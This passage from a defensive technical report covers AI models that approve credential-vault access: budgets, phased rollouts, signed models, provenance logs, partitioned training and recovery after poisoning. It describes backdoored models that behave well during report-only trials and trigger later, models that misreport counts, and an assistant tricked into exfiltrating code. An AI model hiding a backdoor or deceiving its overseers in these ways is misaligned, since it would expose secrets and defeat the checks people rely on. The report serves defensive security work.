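With the model and the department limits in place, honest users lacked at least one permission they needed in 23 per cent of test tasks, against Noyan's target of less than 10 per cent. The risk reduction figure also includes the removal of needed permissions, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent.

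When the model was bypassed, the combination rules blocked 6 to 31 per cent of legitimate tasks in the three departments they affected. Almost all of the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in the forbidden pair. Checking the pair when an agent tries to use it, instead of before the task starts, should avoid most of these blocks, but Noyan has not tested this.

### Limits on the number of requests

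A rate limit reduces how much an attacker can collect before somebody notices. If each account can obtain five secrets a day, an attacker with one account can get at most five of the 40 low-risk secrets on the first day. An attacker with eight accounts could get all 40, so the company also needs a limit on the model's total approvals across all accounts. The vault should keep the count, because a compromised model could misreport it.

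Parkinson and colleagues propose a budget that access uses up over time and that slowly refills. Ignoring any extra that an owner approves, the total exposure over a period cannot exceed

starting budget + refill rate × time

With a starting budget of 20 secret-hours and a refill of 2 an hour, the model could grant at most 20 + 2 × 24 = 68 secret-hours in a day. Without the budget, an attacker who kept renewing access to 40 secrets could get 960.

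In Parkinson and colleagues' design, repeated requests also use up more of the budget. They illustrate this with a simulated coding assistant that an attacker has tricked into collecting private code, one repository a minute. The assistant could open eight repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the system combined its next 22 requests into a single question for the owner. A separate fixed rule, which no budget could override, stopped the assistant from publishing the code. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so the simulation isn't evidence of how well a budget would work in practice.

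Rate limits can't stop an attacker who needs only one secret. They can also block honest staff during a major failure, when everybody needs access at once, and an attacker could deliberately use up the limit to lock them out.

They also do not prevent harmless-looking grants from adding up. A contractor might obtain a list of servers one day and a map of the network the next, and within a week have enough information for an attack. In the work they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the total information an agent uses to what its original task required.

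### Report-only trials and phased rollouts

Microsoft's Entra service lets administrators run a sign-in policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have done without enforcing it. A company could test an access-decision model in the same way. People would decide all 600 requests a month without seeing the model's answers, and the company would then compare their decisions with the model's.

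A phased rollout gives the model real authority over a few secrets at first, then over more. Delinea strongly recommends testing each new profile on low-risk secrets. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to increase an agent's access and independence gradually and reduce them after failures.

A compromised model can do no direct harm in a report-only trial, because its answers grant no access. But a good result is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because the attacker can wait until the trial ends to use the trigger.

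The phased rollout accepts some risk from the start but caps the loss at each stage. However, good decisions about 40 low-risk secrets are weak evidence of how the model would treat a request for a domain administrator password. A clean record could therefore justify giving the model more secrets of the same kind, but not removing a hard limit.

### Whether models should approve requests alone

National cyber agencies tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, in joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. One of their hypothetical scenarios resembles the case of a corrupted approver. A company gives an agent wide powers to approve purchases, and an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to it, then approves payments under the agent's trusted identity. The logs look legitimate,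 which delays detection.

Australia's manual used to recommend that AI applications flag risky actions for human approval, with each organisation defining what was risky. Since September, it has recommended that they require human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action, which would clearly include releasing a domain administrator password. The same document recommends basing access decisions on risk and context, so the Australian Signals Directorate isn't opposed to using risk scores.

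The best argument for decide mode is that without it, organisations may choose permanent access rather than careful human review. Suppose an administrator needs a password ten times a month and waits an hour for each approval. A manager will be tempted to end the delays by making the access permanent, which exposes the password through that account for about 720 hours a month, compared with 20 hours for ten automatic two-hour grants.

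This argument holds even if the model is compromised. An attacker who steals an account with permanent access can use that access at any time without making a request. If the account has no permanent access, the attacker must make a request, which leaves a record and counts towards the rate limit. Even if the model approves every request, the attacker gets no more access than permanent rights would have given, as long as people can request only the secrets they would otherwise have had permanent access to.

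When approval is slow, requesters may also ask for eight hours of access when they need one, to avoid asking again, and approvers with a long queue may accept requests without reading them. Automatically approving routine requests would give those approvers more time to review the few that matter.

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures consistent with this. One company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and another found that identities in its customers' cloud systems used only 1 per cent of their permissions. Neither figure is proof, because most of the prompts may have deserved approval and companies grant unnecessary permissions for many reasons besides slow approvers.

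The case for decide mode is weakest for the highest rights, because requests for them are relatively rare. Suppose 12 of the 600 monthly requests are for domain administrator passwords. Having two people spend five minutes on each takes two hours a month. If the model decides the other 588, it saves 49 of the 50 hours that human approvers would have spent on all 600. So the company would lose very little of the time saved by keeping the model out of decisions that could give an attacker control of the whole domain.

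A company can prepare for night-time emergencies with an on-call rota and a sealed emergency account that sets off an alert when anyone uses it. These measures address the concern, which supporters of decide mode could raise, that an emergency can't wait for two people. He and Yu likewise keep emergency access separate from the broker's automated path, with its own authentication and records.

The value of automatic approval depends largely on what a company would do without the model. If it would otherwise leave people with permanent access to low-risk secrets, automatic approval within a fixed policy is probably an improvement. If it already has human approvers who answer quickly and refuse bad requests, the model mainly saves time, and it gives attackers another way to gain access. Fast approval also adds risk if it leads the company to let 100 people request a secret that only three could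 use before, because a hostile model could then release the secret through any of those 100 accounts.

### When the fixed policy is wrong

All these limits depend on the policy being right. Suppose the company classified its 40 low-risk secrets by hand, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error for each. The chance that at least one is a misclassified powerful credential is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. A hostile model could release that credential without breaking any rule.

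Policies can also forbid too much. In Noyan's dataset, five of the 600 tasks needed a permission that the department's limits didn't allow. A version of the combination rules with no exceptions for individual departments removed a permission in seven of 100 test tasks, and in six of those the model had been right to grant it. Staff who keep running into such rules will ask for exceptions, and each exception makes the policy harder to check.

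An attacker may find it easier to change the policy than to poison the model. Someone with permission to edit the policy could move a domain administrator password into the low-risk group, after which even an unpoisoned model might approve the request. The broker that He and Yu built refuses certificates issued under an out-of-date policy, but it would still enforce a current policy that someone had tampered with. The model's own service account should have no right to edit the policy, and any change should require two people.

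Fixed policies are much easier to test than models. If the rules depend only on the secret, the requester's department and whether the requester is an employee or a contractor, 400 secrets and 12 departments give 400 × 12 × 2 = 9,600 combinations. Software can check them all after every edit and list the results that changed. An edit meant for one secret should change at most 24 results, so a longer list is a reason to stop the edit before it takes effect.

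## Protecting the model's data and recovering after a compromise

Fixed limits reduce the harm a corrupted model can do, but they don't make the model harder to corrupt or easier to repair. To protect and repair it, a company needs to know where each training record came from, who changed the model, and which earlier version it can still trust.

### A record of where each decision came from

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend keeping a signed, append-only ledger of changes to training data. People can add entries to such a ledger but can't edit or delete them.

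Logs designed to reveal tampering often rely on hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, someone who changes entry 5,000 from "refused" to "approved" creates a mismatch with the hash stored in entry 5,001. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the company should also save the latest hash every day on a system that the log's administrators can't change.

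Each training record should include the request's number in the vault's log, who or what decided it, and which program copied it into the table. How much this helps against the 60 forged facilities records depends on who made them. If a data engineer inserted them, none would match a grant in the vault's log, so a comparison before training would find all 60. If a dishonest approver granted 60 real requests, every record would match and the comparison would miss the attack. Once somebody discovered it, though, the company could use the log details to find and remove the records of everything the approver had granted.

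The company should also mark which decisions the model made. If the model decides 588 of the 600 monthly requests and the company trains the next version on all 600, the new model will mostly learn to copy the old one, including any backdoor.

The NSA and its partners advise checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the company should abandon the run and audit the whole database. They also say user feedback needs the same protection as other training data. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 30 dishonest ratings a month to supply 5 per cent of the feedback. If the company accepted at most five ratings a month from each person, the attacker would need six accounts. A second person could also review ratings before they are added to the training data.

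Two other parts of the guidance are less useful here. The agencies suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift, and that abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. A company that followed this rule would probably miss the attacker who raised a baseline by half a secret a day for 100 days. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but Clarke and colleagues found that this can make a backdoor stronger.

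### What a signed model file proves

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to sign a model. Software computes a hash for each of the model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. Before the server loads the model, it recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. CoSAI recommends doing this as close to loading as possible, because an attacker could replace a file after an earlier check.

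Signing model files would stop the swapped file in Hawkins's SageMaker scenario only if the stolen credentials don't also give access to the signing key and the server refuses to load a file that fails the signature check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers such as NVIDIA now sign their models, but that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual.

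A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is clean. If the company trains a classifier on the 60 forged records and then signs it, the signature is valid. CoSAI therefore also recommends signed statements of how each model was made and what data and components went into it. If the company later finds the forgeries, it can use these statements to identify every model trained on the forged records.

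A signature can also cover a different file from the one being run. Many people run language models in a quantised form, which stores each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. The original developer may have signed the full-size model, but somebody else usually makes the smaller file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of models in one such format, GGUF. None included enough detail about the conversion for an outsider to rebuild the smaller file exactly and compare it with the published one.

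When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. A company that wants a smaller model can avoid the problem by converting a signed original itself and signing the result, though it would still have to trust the original developer.

### Two people for every change

When a language model approves access requests, changing the instructions in its prompts can alter its decisions as much as changing its parameters. The company should therefore require a second person to approve changes to the model, its prompts, its checks and its approval threshold.

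In a draft outline from January, NIST (2026) warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves. It suggests giving the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the monitoring software separate identities, each with access only to the data and model files it needs. An attacker who stole the monitoring account then couldn't rewrite the training table. The outline also proposes controls on configuration changes and on who may make them, but so far gives only the controls' names. Two-person approval would extend the dual authorisation that NIST's main catalogue already describes.

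The work is at an early stage. NIST's January outline gives two examples, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, and neither involves granting access. NIST had planned a full draft by June, but in October the outline was still the latest version on the project's page. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because of an executive order on terminology.

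To give the second approver something to judge, the company could run last month's 600 requests through the old and new versions and show the approver every decision that changed. A new check that approves all low-risk requests would probably change many decisions. But an instruction to approve any request containing a secret phrase would change none, so the approver has to read the new text too.

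### Keeping the model's grants away from its data

These protections fail if the model can grant someone administrative control over them. A domain administrator can edit training records or replace a model file on any server in the domain. If the log and signing key are also kept in the domain, one wrongful grant of domain administrator access lets an attacker rewrite the log and sign the corrupted model. Requiring two people to approve changes doesn't prevent this, because a domain administrator can create two accounts and use both.

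The company should therefore keep the model's data, logs, signing keys and backups in a separate system with its own administrators. The model should have no part in granting access to that system. *Octo Tempest*, Microsoft's guide to recovering from attacks by the criminal group of that name, similarly recommends separating cloud administrator accounts so that an attacker can't move between the company's own directory and the cloud.

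The company can check the separation by listing every credential the model can release and tracing what someone with that credential could change, including by taking over other accounts. If they could change the training table or get to the signing key, a single bad grant could corrupt the next model.

### Training many models on separate data

Some false approvals will go unnoticed even with careful records, so researchers have looked for training methods that can tolerate a few. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed rule to divide the training data into separate parts according to each record's contents, and trains one model on each part. The models vote on every new request, and the answer with the most votes wins.

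Because each record trains only one model, one inserted record can change at most one vote. When it does, one answer loses a vote and the other gains it, so the gap shrinks by two. This gives the guarantee

records that cannot reverse the result = (winning votes − losing votes) / 2, rounded down

Suppose 101 models vote 80 to 21 to refuse a request. The refusal is guaranteed to hold against up to 29 inserted records, which is (80 − 21) / 2 = 29.5 rounded down. If an attacker inserts 29 records and each one changes a vote, the result is 51 to 50 and the system still refuses. With 30, the result could be 50 to 51 and the system would approve, although the attack might still fail because some records may change no votes.

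An altered record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. The same vote is therefore safe against only 14 altered records. If an attacker can change only the recorded outcomes, the company can use a variant that assigns records to parts without using the outcome, which makes the vote safe against 29 altered records again.

Even a unanimous vote of 101 models is guaranteed against only 50 inserted records, so the 60 facilities forgeries exceed the limit. They might still fail if the attacker couldn't predict the assignment rule. Some models would then receive several forgeries, so 60 different forgeries would reach only about 45 models, too few to overturn a unanimous refusal. An attacker who knew the rule could adjust each forgery to reach a different model.

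### What the guarantee costs

Each model is trained on much less data. With 12,000 access records split among 101 models, each model learns from about 119, of which only two or three concern the facilities department. Levine and Feizi measured the resulting loss in performance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training.

| Number of models | Images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Inserted or removed images that at least half the test results withstand |
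|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None, because fewer than half are correct |

More models should raise the guarantee, but here they became so inaccurate that their votes were closer and the guarantee fell. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, 1,200 models still reached 95.9 per cent accuracy, and at least half the results withstood 448 changes. An access classifier with simple, consistent rules to learn might perform more like the models trained on MNIST, but a company would have to test it.

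The guarantee also covers only the training data, not forged tickets, prompt injection, false memories or a replaced model file. It preserves the decision that clean models would have made, even if that decision is a wrong approval. For backdoors, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already work on models trained on clean data.

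### Newer results

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improved the guarantee by using each record to train several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partitioned training can come within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the paper's conjecture is true and each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

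The original guarantee assumes that one false record always changes a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, this gave a median guarantee of 219 changed labels with 10 models, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. In some tests, a single model trained on all the data had a stronger guarantee than a group. However, the method does not cover inserted records, and its main results are exact only for idealised, infinitely wide neural networks.

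Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended partitioned training to language models that choose which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a small model. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the copies, as a group, choose a particular wrong tool.

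The group of 500 copies chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the original model. But running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, while the original model took 0.3 seconds. A company could run them in parallel if it paid for the extra hardware. All 500 copies also start from the same original model, so the guarantee wouldn't cover poisoning that happened before the company obtained that model.

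In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of the data used to train models on human preferences. For one model and target, a group of 20 models reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent. This suggests that partitioning can help against real attacks that exceed the guarantee.

Sparse data still seriously limit partitioned training. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that learn from connections between items, a natural way to represent who uses which system. When an attacker could falsify both labels and connections, the data typically supported only about 10 models, which provided almost no useful guarantee against even one false entry. Partitioned training therefore seems most promising for large, repetitive sets of access requests and least promising for rare requests for domain administrator passwords.

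### Recovering in the right order

Suppose a larger company makes 300 grants a day and discovers that somebody corrupted its model 40 days ago. It should first save copies of the model, its data and its logs as evidence, then take these steps:

1. Stop automatic decisions, so that the attacker can't use the model to replace the access that the company removes.
2. End live sessions and cancel grants that haven't expired.
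3. Replace exposed credentials, starting with those that give the most control.
4. Search for new accounts and changed policies.
5. Restore a trusted model.
6. Rebuild baselines from reviewed data.

The first three steps should be done in quick succession, because ending a session may warn the attacker. People then have to make the decisions the model used to make. At five minutes each, 300 grants a day take 25 hours of approvers' time, so the company should plan in advance which requests can wait.

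Replacing passwords doesn't remove every way in. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign, active since May, in which attackers took over cloud accounts and then added new sign-in methods. Defenders had to remove those methods as well as end the attackers' sessions. In some companies, a separate server verifies users' identities when they sign in to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft warns that someone who steals that server's signing certificate can sign in as any user without their password, so the company has to replace the certificate too.

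The company may have to repeat the third step after searching for new accounts, because an attacker with a hidden administrator account could copy the new passwords as soon as the company sets them. It should therefore change the most powerful credentials again. *Octo Tempest* recommends removing the old administrator accounts' permissions and creating new accounts.

### Why restoring the model is not enough

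The model decides only new requests, so an attacker who already has access can keep it after the company restores a clean model. Any accounts they created and keys they copied still work, and any policies they weakened stay weakened.

The Russian intelligence-linked group Midnight Blizzard used this kind of access against Microsoft in an attack beginning in late 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise*, the group took over an old test application that had powerful rights. It then created a new user account and used it to authorise malicious applications, which gave it access to employees' mailboxes. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Shares New Guidance in Wake of 'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattack* notes that such applications can let attackers keep their access despite efforts to remove them. A company recovering from a poisoned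 model would have to look for the same kinds of accounts and applications, although this attack didn't involve such a model.

Another reason to restore the model only after the search is that an attacker who still controls the training server can corrupt the restored version.

The company then needs a version of the model from before the corruption began, but it may be hard to tell when that was. If the attacker changed everything at once, a signed copy from 41 days ago would do. If false records built up over 20 months, as in the facilities example, the company has to remove the suspect records and retrain the model. With a hosted language model, the corruption may be in prompts, stored notes or policy pages, in which case the company has to restore those instead. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) includes a playbook for detecting poisoned training data, and CoSAI lists others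 for false memories and poisoned document stores.

Baselines come last because rebuilding them depends on knowing which activity was genuine. A scorer that learns from the last 14 days of activity would have learned only from activity since the corruption. The company could rebuild its baselines from earlier activity or from reviewed recent activity, then use them as fixed references for a drift cap.

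### Rechecking 12,000 grants

At 300 grants a day, the company made 12,000 grants over 40 days. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, checking them all would take 6,000 hours. If 2 per cent of them, or 240, carried the highest rights, checking only those would take 120 hours, or about four working days for four people.

For each of the 240 grants, the reviewer should check the stated reason against evidence the requester couldn't change, then look at what the account did during the session. As with alerts, the company should select these grants by the rights they gave, not by the model's risk scores.

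It could then run the other 11,760 through the trusted model. If that model refused 1 per cent of them, people would have about 118 more to check, which would take 59 hours. This should happen soon after the 240 are checked, since an attacker may have used a lesser credential to reach a more powerful one.

The review depends on the company having kept its records. If it deletes session recordings after 30 days, it has none for the first 3,000 grants, including about 60 of the most powerful. The corruption may also have begun more than 40 days ago. If it began 60 days ago, there are 18,000 grants to check, so the company should extend the review whenever it finds an earlier bad grant.

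### Emergency accounts

Administrators still need access while the model is off, and they may not be able to trust the vault or the usual sign-in system either. Microsoft recommends having one or two emergency administrator accounts, often called "break glass" accounts, that are exempt from conditional access rules so that a mistaken or malicious rule can't lock everybody out.

The same exemption makes these accounts dangerous. They hold permanent, powerful rights with fewer checks than ordinary administrator accounts, so anyone who steals one can bypass both the model and many of the limits around it. The company could keep a physical security key for each account in a safe that takes two people to open. It should not keep the only copy of the credentials in the vault, because staff couldn't get them if the vault failed, and a corrupted model might release them to an attacker.

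Any use of an emergency account should trigger an alert through a fixed rule rather than a behavioural score, because the attacker may have shifted the scores. If staff use these accounts only four times a year, including tests, the security team can investigate every alert.

Regular tests matter because an emergency account can stop working without anyone noticing, for example when its security key fails. The company should also check the account at the start of a recovery, because an attacker with administrator rights over the same directory could have reset its password, disabled it or kept it as another way back in.
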